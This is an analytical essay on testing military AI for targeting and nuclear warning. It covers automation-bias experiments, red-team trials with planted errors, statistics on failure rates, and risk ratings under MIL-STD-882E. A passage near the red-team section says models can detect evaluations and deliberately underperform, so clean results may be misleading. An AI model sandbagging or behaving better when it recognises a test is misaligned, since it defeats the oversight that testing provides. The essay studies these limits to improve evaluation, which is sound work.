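Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of cases, compared with 23 percent for the civilians. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the aid was described as extensively tested, but that description made almost no difference to the civilians.

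Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. Civilians switched to a wrong answer in 9 percent of 1,592 trials. Those trials seem to include all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct by design in about half of them. If so, the civilians followed closer to 18 percent of the wrong recommendations.

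Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain why cadets did better, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that civilians were worse at identifying aircraft, so they had good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, they identified 52 percent correctly, barely better than chance, while cadets identified 77 percent. When a machine summarises a thousand intelligence reports, an officer who knows aircraft well may be just as dependent on it as those civilians were on advice about aircraft.

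The experiment probably also makes people look more alert than they would be at work, because people soon learn to be careful with advice that is wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A military tool that is right 99 times out of 100 might therefore be safer on average but leave its users less able to catch the one error.

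Teaching operators to distrust the machine can also kill people. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Such a crew would score well in a trial that counts only how often people follow bad advice.

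### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with serving personnel in a series of short experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The second took place in Las Vegas in August 2025. The software made recommendations in under 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people alone, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The Department of War reported that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to that of people. For one tool, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gave a more cautious account and quoted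 an official who still wanted a human to decide.

In the third experiment, AI tools produced courses of action (outline plans for a commander to choose from) in under a minute. According to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans met the standard. The officer in charge said the team had seen no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors.

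The gains in speed are impressive, but the comparison slightly favors the software because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. The low human score also needs to be explained before anyone relies on it. The trained officers got half their plans wrong, possibly because the problem was unusually hard or the equipment was unfamiliar.

Validity is also a narrow standard. *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for models that make military decisions, criticises evaluations that measure tactical success but ignore legal and ethical limits. A tactically valid plan can still target a school if it relies on an outdated record, as reportedly happened at Minab.

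An officer checking 6,000 solutions in the hour it took to produce them would have 0.6 seconds for each. At 70 percent validity, 1,800 would be bad, and at 97 percent, 180 would be. In practice the software would have to rank the options and show the officer a few, so the officer would also depend on the ranking. The main published results describe how good the plans were, but a commander also needs to know how many of the bad ones the operators noticed.

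### Planting known errors

A red team could test operators directly by hiding errors in the software's output and counting how many they catch. Horowitz and Kahn ran a simple version of this test with civilians and pictures of aircraft. No public trial seems to have done the same with officers using fielded command software.

Suppose a command wants to test the people who review its target-ranking software. The red team copies the system onto isolated computers and loads an old exercise whose correct answers are known. It then plants several kinds of mistakes: a clinic still listed as the barracks it was years ago, a decoy marked as a real launcher, and an enemy unit that a language model invented. The red team makes sure the system contains evidence that would expose each mistake, because otherwise reviewers could catch it only by luck.

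Twenty officers each review two lists of 200 targets. They have a minute per target for one list and ten seconds for the other, and half of them start with the faster list. Each list contains two planted mistakes, which makes 40 at each speed. The officers know that the software can be wrong, but not how often. The results might look like this:

| Time per target | Planted mistakes caught | Correct targets wrongly rejected | Mistakes missed in a list of 1,000 targets with 10 wrong |
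|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 34 of 40 (85%) | 3% | 1 or 2 |
| Ten seconds | 18 of 40 (45%) | 2% | 5 or 6 |

The last column gives the commander an estimate of how many wrong targets would get past a human who reviews every target at a given speed. The column before it is needed to detect misleading success, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every mistake. Another group should review the same targets without the software's recommendations, to show whether the software makes people less careful or the mistakes are just hard to see.

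Realistic trials are difficult mainly because they take a lot of people's time. With one mistake per hundred targets, officers have to review 4,000 targets to get 40 chances to catch one. Catching 18 of the 40 would still be compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 30 to 60 percent. Planting more mistakes would give a more precise estimate, but would also put the officers on their guard. One solution is to spread the mistakes over months of ordinary exercises. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners check. A military command would have to use a copy of its system, because a target planted on the live one could be treated as real.

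If two officers review each target, the trial should test them together, with the information they would have in a real crisis, because sharing a screen can lead both to miss the same mistake.

For a warning centre, the same method would mean feeding false attack data to duty officers in a simulator and recording whether they put the bombers on alert. Some runs would have to simulate a real attack, or the officers would soon learn that the right answer is always to do nothing.

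### What promises of human control require

According to Jensen and colleagues, all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In the United States, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The section mentions the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions.

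A red team can use section 1638 to design tests of whether any AI output could reach a weapon without a person acting, or whether a model involved in validating messages could accept a forged order. But the section is a statement of policy and doesn't itself require any tests. It sets no limit on how often operators may accept a false warning, and no minimum time for them to examine a warning. A president who ordered a strike because of a false AI assessment would still have taken the positive human action that the section describes.

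The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI, partly to reduce automation bias. It is not legally binding, and a state can follow that advice by holding a course without measuring whether the people who took it catch more errors.

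## How much a clean test result proves

Suppose the warning centre's AI model examines 300 recordings of satellite data from ordinary days and never reports an attack. The commander wants to know how often it will raise a false alarm in service. The 300 clean results rule out a high rate, but they don't show that the model will never raise one. A short calculation gives the upper limit on the rate.

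### From no failures to a failure rate

If a model fails a fraction p of all checks, the chance that it passes all of n independent checks is (1 − p)^n. A model with a 1 percent failure rate would pass all of 300 checks only about 5 percent of the time. Passing 300 checks without a failure therefore supports the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

The general rule comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of clean checks. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Claiming a failure rate of at most one in a million therefore requires about three million clean checks. A lower confidence level requires fewer. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates learned control policies, needs about 45 failure-free runs of a simulated robot to claim a failure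 rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence.

A warning system runs all the time. At one check a minute, it makes about 526,000 checks a year, so even a false-alarm rate of one in a million checks means roughly one false alarm every two years.

| Clean checks | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | False alarms this still allows, at one check a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 14 a day |
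| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | One a week |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | One every two years |
| 158 million | 1 in 53 million | One a century |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. The same rule applies to missed attacks, but for those the centre has only simulations to count.

### Enemies, seasons and updates

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same mix of conditions as real use, and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions can easily fail in a warning centre.

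Three million one-minute checks amount to nearly six years of recordings, but each minute of sky looks much like the next, so the checks are not independent. If a fault appears only when the sun reaches a certain position each autumn, six years of recordings include only about six occasions when it could appear, and checks from other times are no evidence about it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which small departures from independence greatly affected the reliability an assessor could claim.

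An enemy breaks the second assumption on purpose. Suppose one input in ten million fools the model. Three million random tests would probably miss it, and the 3/n limit would be correct for random inputs. But an enemy who finds that input can send it whenever doing so helps them, and the model will fail each time.

Updates break the third assumption. A military command that installs a new model every few weeks can't simply add the old model's clean record to the new one's. Even without an update, a new type of missile or an ageing sensor can change the data the model receives.

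### A million years of testing

Civil aviation met this problem decades ago, because its regulators wanted catastrophic failures of critical equipment to occur less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long it would take to test for a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. One copy of the system would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

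Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. If an observer knows only that a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, then under their assumptions the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A warning model that has run for two years without failing therefore has a one-in-two chance of lasting two more years and a one-in-six chance of lasting ten more.

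Fixing bugs during testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In test data from one command and control system, after 40 failures the total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Littlewood and Strigini also cite some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

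Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly, and a warning model might be one. The number of tests would no longer be the obstacle if a computer could simulate a one-minute check in a tenth of a second. The 158 million checks in the table would then take six months on one machine, or about a day on 200.

An unrealistic simulation can limit how much a clean test result proves. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that other doubts then mattered more, because the simulator may be wrong, and so may the program that marks each answer right or wrong. An assessor who sees a one-in-twenty chance that the simulator omits something important gains very little from running it for another month.

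They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can establish, since the limit varies with the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, similarly argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A small program that compares two sensor readings is a much better candidate for this than a neural network that interprets satellite images.

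### Proof, prior evidence and smaller consequences

Instead of relying on testing, engineers might prove that a small program never sends an alert unless two kinds of sensor report a launch. The proof would cover every input. Littlewood and Strigini accept the value of such proofs but point out that they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

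Assessors can also count evidence from before the test, such as the developer's record, but this helps less than it seems to. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes that is 90 percent, which is too low to support a claim that the chance of failure is one in a million. A short test can't make up the difference, because an assessor can believe after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours without failing only if they believed roughly that at the start.

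Salako and Muhammad calculate how many more clean tests an assessor needs when they assume less about the failure rate beforehand. Suppose an assessor wants to be 99 percent sure that software will handle its next 46 demands. If they start by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, they need 4,602 clean tests. If they commit to only part of that belief and assume the worst about the rest, they need between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on which part they commit to.

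Testing may also fail to show how much redundancy helps when three teams write three versions of a program and the majority decides. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli show that the real figure could be once in ten million hours, a thousand times worse, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

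The remaining reply, and the one best suited to a warning centre, is to avoid needing such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of British nuclear power stations, where guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further protection. If a false warning from the AI only makes an officer look at the raw sensor data, the centre might tolerate one a month. It could support a claim that the AI meets that rate with about 131,000 clean checks, or three months of real recordings. If the same warning sends crews to their bombers, one a month is intolerable, and the centre may be unable to gather enough evidence for a safe rate. Even when a warning only prompts a check, the officer has to look at the data properly each time, which gets harder after a year of false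 warnings.

### Searching for rare failures

Random testing wastes most of its effort on easy cases. In importance sampling, testers make dangerous conditions much more common than they are in reality. To correct for this, they weight each result by the probability of its conditions in real life divided by their probability in the test.

Suppose sunlight strikes both satellites at a bad angle in one check out of 10,000, and the model mistakes that sunlight for an attack one time in 100. The true rate of these false alarms is one in a million, so testers sampling at random would need about a million checks to see one. Instead, they put the bad sunlight into half of 20,000 simulated checks. They see about 100 false alarms and give each a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million.

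This method needs far fewer checks, but it covers only the danger the testers thought of. The other 10,000 checks contained no bad sunlight and no failures. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate from all other causes could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the rate the testers measured. Their estimate also depends on knowing how often the bad sunlight angle really occurs.

In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as cloud, sensor noise and late messages, and receives a reward when the system fails. The reward is larger if the disturbances were plausible, so over many runs the program tends towards the most likely path to a failure. Engineers have used the method to test software that prevents aircraft collisions. It is good at finding combinations of disturbances that no person would write into a test plan. However, it produces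 examples rather than a failure rate, and finding no failure may only mean that the search got stuck. It also can't try anything the simulator leaves out.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from tests in which none occurred. A prompt that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one the next time. They measure that chance for each test prompt, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its words or by running the prompt many times. They then look at how the highest chance among the prompts rises as the number of prompts increases.

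The method turns each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest prompts, the score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With invented figures for a planning tool that occasionally recommends an unlawful target, it might look like this:

| Number of prompts | Chance of a bad answer from the worst prompt |
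|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 180 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 50 (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tried this on older Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts for the worst prompt were that close 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single prompt was very dangerous, because many small chances add up.

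A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer would know there is something to fix whether the forecast is one bad answer a year or ten. The larger problem for a military staff is that the forecasts depend on prompts being of the same kinds in use as in testing. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. A staff in a real crisis would ask different questions from those it asked in peacetime exercises.

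### When a red team finds nothing

A red team doesn't choose its attacks at random, so the number it tried is a poor measure of how much its failure to break the system proves. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) offers a better measure, which is how much more likely the team would have been to break an unsafe model than an acceptable one.

Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If unsafe models misbehave once in 1,000 answers and acceptable ones half as often, an ordinary set of test prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. A high success rate therefore doesn't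 prove that a test is good. DARPA's SABER score has a related weakness, because it can rise only because the attackers improve.

Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and few red teams know their own. A command could estimate its team's by giving the team several copies of a system, some with a planted flaw, without saying which. That would be expensive, but without a trial like this the commander can't tell whether a clean result means the system is sound or the team is weak.

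Kaur finds that ordinary test sets work well for common failures. A clean run of 520 prompts cuts the odds that a model misbehaves in 1 percent of answers, rather than half a percent, by a factor of about 14. The same run cuts the odds that the rate is one in 1,000, rather than one in 2,000, by a factor of only 1.3. The errors that matter most in nuclear command would have to be much rarer than either of those rates.

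All these calculations fail if the model can detect a test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If a model detects the test once and behaves well from then on, three million clean answers may all result from that one detection. The answers are then not independent trials, and adding more barely helps.

The Claude model that mistook a real company's system for part of an exercise shows that models look for signs that they are being tested, and can misread them. A model could also mistake a test for real use, or correctly recognize it as a test, and in either case be more careful in the test than in service. Military exercises contain plenty of clues, such as invented country names and suspiciously tidy data. A red team can remove some of these clues by building tests from real logs, then check whether the model can tell the tests from real use.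 If it fails, that would be reassuring, though a model that underperforms on purpose could also do so on this check.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

If two red teams examine the same system separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the flaws, there are 30 in total. Together the teams found 25 different flaws, so both missed 5. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch.

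The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the two teams find flaws independently, but neither assumption is likely to hold. Littlewood and Strigini explain why programs written by separate teams don't fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

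The effect on the estimate can be large. Suppose nine of the ten shared flaws were so obvious that any team would find them. Among the rest, the first team found 11 and the second found 6, with one in common. The same calculation now gives 11 × 6 / 1, or 66 difficult flaws, and adding the nine obvious ones makes 75. That leaves 50 unfound instead of 5, from the same lists. The estimate of 50 is very unreliable because it depends on a single shared flaw, but the estimate of 5 is very unreliable too.

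The estimate also misses flaws in any blind spot the teams share. If neither team had access to the maintenance procedures, those procedures could contain any number of flaws without changing the overlap. The estimate of five is therefore closer to a minimum, unless the teams deliberately searched in different places, which shrinks the overlap and raises the estimate. In the Software Engineering Institute's drone exercise, the blue team had foreseen 10 of the red team's 21 attacks. The same reasoning suggests that blue had foreseen at most about half of all possible attacks.

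Using two teams is still worthwhile, because a small overlap in their findings is a clear sign that many flaws remain. A large overlap, however, might only reflect similar training. The count also doesn't measure severity. The five missing flaws could all be spelling mistakes, or one of them could lead to a false launch warning.

### A maximum probability of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want nuclear-armed states to agree on a numerical limit for the risk of an accidental nuclear launch, such as below 1 in 10,000,000 per year, whatever mix of AI and other technology a state uses. Their model is the regulation of nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation, and it lets designers choose how to meet many safety goals. Saltini and Pan argue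 that a promise to keep humans in the loop, by contrast, guarantees no particular level of safety.

To calculate the risk, analysts would draw event trees, which start from a fault and follow each safeguard that might stop it. A very simple one, with invented numbers, could be:

- an AI model invents threat data once a year;
- automatic checks miss it 1 time in 100;
- officers then miss it 1 time in 100;
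- leaders order a launch because of it 1 time in 1,000.

These numbers multiply to exactly the limit of 1 in 10 million per year. But if the officers rely on the same data as the automatic checks, they might miss half of what the checks miss. The risk is then 5 in a million, 50 times the limit. The last number, how often a president would act on a false warning, is even less certain because nobody can measure it. A full analysis would add up the risks from many such trees, including some for faults that no one has thought of.

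No test or historical record could confirm that the total risk of an accidental launch is as low as one in 10 million a year. By the 3/n rule, that would take 30 million years without an accidental launch. The world has had about 70, and that record alone supports an upper limit of around 4 percent a year.

Saltini and Pan acknowledge some of this. They say the technique handles human and organisational factors poorly, want to keep layers of redundant safeguards, and accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would expose how little the promise of human control guarantees. This is optimistic about governments, since one that can't calculate the risk could publish a favourable guess, and a rival couldn't check it without seeing the designs.

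The method is more convincing for comparing two designs than for certifying one. In the tree, the risk rises by a factor of 50 if adding an AI model removes the officers' separate view of the sensors. That result doesn't depend on the figure for the president, which is unknowable but the same in both designs. Comparing designs would also fit the broader goal Saltini and Pan propose, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use.

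### Strategic Command's reliability figures

US Strategic Command already calculates probabilities for its nuclear forces, but for the opposite problem of whether weapons will work when the President orders their use. *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored June 2020 instruction that the Nautilus Institute, which Hayes directs, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

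The instruction estimates a weapon's chance of arriving at its target by multiplying several probabilities, including the chances that it survives until launch, works, and gets through enemy defences. The services must separately measure and report the chance that crews receive a valid order and carry out every step in time, but the calculation leaves this figure out. Hayes uses made-up numbers to show the difference this omission can make. If a missile works 90 percent of the time and its crew receives and carries out the order 85 percent of the time, the combined chance is 76.5 percent.

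Hayes also doubts the figures themselves. Each service chooses how to calculate crew reliability, subject to Strategic Command's approval, so the results may not be comparable. The instruction grades one airborne radio link green at 99 percent connectivity and red below 96 percent, but connectivity is measured in peacetime. In a nuclear war, explosions would disrupt radio signals, aircraft would move out of range and generators would run out of fuel. Hayes draws on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, who argued that connectivity would change so much during an attack that no single probability could describe it.

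In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months, and that he couldn't really explain why the system worked so well. By the 3/n rule, that record only shows that the peacetime rate is unlikely to be above one loss every nine months, and it is hardly evidence of how the system would perform in wartime.

The criticism of the missing factor is arithmetically correct, but the omission may not mislead anyone, because commanders see the crew figures separately and may combine them in documents that remain secret. Hayes also argues that inflated reliability figures could make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. This is conjecture, since the instruction contains no evidence about how presidents use such figures, but a red team could reasonably test it in an exercise with senior officials.

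The 2020 instruction has no measures designed for AI, and Strategic Command may have revised it since. Hayes suggests adding rates of false and missed detections, resistance to hostile inputs, the time people take to work with the software, and failures that could hit several systems at once. Those numbers would have the same weakness as the radio grades if they were collected on quiet days. Testers would have to cut links, remove sensors and feed in false data to learn much about how the systems would perform in the conditions in which commanders would need them.

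## Fixing the errors found and deciding on release

When a red team breaks a system, someone has to repair it, test the repair and decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. Suppose a red team is testing the model that looks for missile launchers in drone video. The team finds that when the sun is low, the model also marks water tankers, buses and timber lorries as launchers. It makes this error in 60 of 200 pictures of such vehicles. If an officer trusts one of these marks, a strike could kill the driver of a water tanker.

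### Finding the cause

The developers first have to reproduce the error, so the red team gives them the model version, the settings and pictures that trigger it. A classifier with frozen weights should give the same answers each time, but a language model may not. For an error in a language model's advice, the team would have to run the prompt many times and report how often the bad answer appears. The team also keeps other pictures secret for the retest, much as the Air Force's nuclear checkers leave their methods out of their discrepancy reports.

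The engineers then change one thing at a time. When they edit the shadows out of the 200 pictures, the model marks 4 vehicles instead of 60. When they add long shadows to pictures taken at midday, it starts marking buses. In the training data, drones had filmed nearly all the launchers at dawn or dusk and nearly all the civilian lorries around midday, so the model learned to mark long vehicles with long shadows as launchers.

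The review screen also contributed to the error. It shows the officer a close crop of each mark, in which a tanker and a launcher look much alike. The cheapest repair is to show more of the picture, which engineers would miss if they looked only at the shadows.

### Rating the risk

US military programmes rate such findings with MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The latest version listed in AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates from 27 September 2023. The Pentagon issued that revision, Change 1, as part of its plan to reduce civilian harm, according to slides by DeLuca. The standard was still in use in May 2026, when a Department of the Air Force safety supplement, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), cited it.

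An assessor first picks one of four severity categories. "Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, or injuries that put three or more people in hospital. "Marginal" covers injuries that make people miss working days, and "negligible" covers lesser injuries. The assessor then estimates how likely the harm is over the system's life. The table uses the example figures in the 2012 text.

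| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

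To use it, the assessor needs to know how often the error would kill someone, not just how often the model makes it:

- over its service life, the system will film about 2,000 large civilian vehicles in low sun;
- the model marks 30 percent of them, or 600;
- the ranking software puts 1 in 20 of those, or 30, high enough for an officer to consider a strike;
- officers miss the mistake 1 time in 10, which leads to 3 strikes on civilians.

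The severity is catastrophic. The chance of at least one such strike is about 95 percent, so the probability is rated "frequent" and the risk is High.

The matrix works less well for the errors that matter most in nuclear command. Its severity scale stops at a single death, so a strike on one tanker and a nuclear war would get the same severity rating. The "remote" probability level also covers a 1,000-fold range. A warning system with a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a nuclear war during its life would rate only as Serious. Programmes may use their own definitions if they get formal approval, according to the standard's text in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*. A warning centre would need to get approval for its own definitions.

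The standard treats software separately, because past data are a poor guide to how often a software function will fail. Assessors rate how much control the software has on a five-category scale, from "autonomous" to "no safety impact". This rating and the severity determine how much analysis and testing the developers must do.

The developers of the launcher model could classify it as "influential", meaning that it informs an operator's decisions but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident. They would then have to analyse its requirements and architecture and carry out in-depth safety tests. The red team could reply that the model belongs in the next category up, which adds an analysis of the detailed design, because officers use the marks to decide whom to strike. If the developers leave the required work unfinished, the omission counts under the standard as a Medium risk in the lower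 category and a Serious one in the higher, so the choice of category also affects who has to accept the risk.

A programme manager may accept Low and Medium risks, according to slides from NDIA, an American defence-industry association. Serious risks go to an official at the level of a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, the head of procurement for that military service. A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

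### Choosing a remedy

Under MIL-STD-882, engineers should eliminate a hazard by choosing a different design if they can. If they can't, they should alter the design to reduce the risk, then add automatic safeguards, then warning devices, and only then rely on procedures and training. Telling officers to be careful with marks made at dawn is therefore the last resort, though also the cheapest. This order doesn't establish which remedy is good enough. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticizes the standard for doing little to define specific mitigation strategies for each level of risk.

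| Remedy | In the example | Place in the order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the AI | Analysts search the video themselves | Eliminates the hazard from the model | Analysts miss launchers and make their own mistakes |
| Narrow the task | Marks tell the drone where to look again but never enter the target list | Design change | Busy staff may start using the marks as targets again |
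| Retrain the model | Developers add civilian vehicles in low sun to the training data | Design change | It may fix only the examples in the training data |
| Filter the inputs | A program blocks pictures with long shadows | Automatic safeguard | It covers only the known trigger, and real launchers move at dawn |
| Add an independent check | An entry needs a matching radar image | Automatic safeguard | One cause may fool both sensors |

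A filter can inspect the text going into and coming out of a language model. When an honest question happens to get a dangerous answer, the filter can block that answer only by detecting that it is dangerous.

Removing the AI prevents its errors, but if analysts working alone find 70 of 100 launchers and the model finds 95, removal also leaves 25 more launchers free to fire at friendly troops. Narrowing the AI's task may be the better compromise, since a false mark then wastes only a few minutes of flying time.

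Suppose the command keeps the model as a source of targets and makes three changes. The radar check stops 49 of every 50 mistaken marks, which reduces the expected number of wrong strikes from 3 to 0.06. With a wider picture on the review screen, officers miss only 1 mistake in 100, which reduces the number to 0.006. Retraining cuts the share of civilian vehicles that the model marks from 30 percent to 3 percent, which reduces it to 0.0006. The risk stays High until the last change lowers it to Serious. The calculation assumes that the three safeguards fail independently, but the tankers that the retrained model still marks may be more likely to get past the radar check and the officer too.

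### Retraining can hide a fault

A programmer can correct ordinary code by finding the faulty condition, changing it and reading the result, and reviewers can trace which other parts of the program the change might break. Nobody can find the weights that represent "long shadow" in a model and correct them in the same way. Retraining adjusts weights throughout the model, so the developers have to judge the repair from the model's answers.

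The table shows how developers could go wrong if they took the shortcut of adding the red team's pictures to the training data and then retesting the model on them. The figures in the last column come from a model that developers retrained on many kinds of vehicle in many kinds of light, without using any of the test pictures.

| Test pictures, all in low sun | Original model | Retrained on the red team's tankers | Retrained on varied vehicles and light |
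|---|---|---|---|
| The red team's tankers, marked as launchers | 30% | 0% | 3% |
| New pictures of tankers, marked as launchers | 30% | 4% | 3% |
| New pictures of buses and timber lorries, marked as launchers | 30% | 29% | 3% |
| Real launchers found | 95% | 94% | 91% |

If testers rerun only the original pictures, the model in the middle column appears fully repaired. It has learned to recognise tankers but still treats a long shadow as a sign of a launcher. The red team's secret pictures expose this fault only if they include other vehicles with long shadows. A retest should therefore keep the suspected cause and vary everything else. Once developers have trained on a test picture, it is no longer evidence that the fault is gone.

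The better repair makes wrong strikes less likely, but it also finds fewer real launchers, which raises another risk. Its 3 percent error rate is also uncertain. If it comes from 6 mistakes in 200 pictures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6 percent. At the upper end, the expected number of wrong strikes is about 1.3 in 1,000 and the risk is High again, so whether the head of procurement has to sign could depend on the results for a few pictures.

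### A new model needs new evidence

A clean test result for one model doesn't apply to a retrained version, or to a new language model that a supplier puts inside a planning tool. Tests of unchanged parts, such as the radar, remain valid, but tests of the officers may not, because people who learned to catch the old model's mistakes could miss the new one's.

Developers can save some work by running the old and new models on the same recordings and comparing the answers. If the models disagree on 600 of 50,000 pictures, analysts can examine those 600 to see what improved and what got worse. But the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both models make, so the red team still needs new tests. A command that wants to install new models within 30 days would have to automate most of this work and keep the red team ready.

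### The Army's Next Generation Command and Control

The Army's new battlefield network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), is a public example of a serious finding and its repair. The reported faults were in the platform's security, not in the accuracy of an AI model. NGC2 combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Some of these applications use AI to help recognise targets or plan missions. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller firms.

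On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a critical internal memo. Its main findings appear in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters story:

- Any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need.
- The system did not log what users did.
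- The Army had not assessed the security of some outside companies' applications.
- One application had 25 high-severity code vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

Chiulli judged that an enemy was so likely to gain lasting, undetectable access that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk", which is a security rating and not one of the four levels in MIL-STD-882. The memo also described "a rush to get capabilities into the system", as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. These findings don't show that an AI model gave a bad answer, but an intruder who could change target data unnoticed could make even an accurate model recommend the wrong target.

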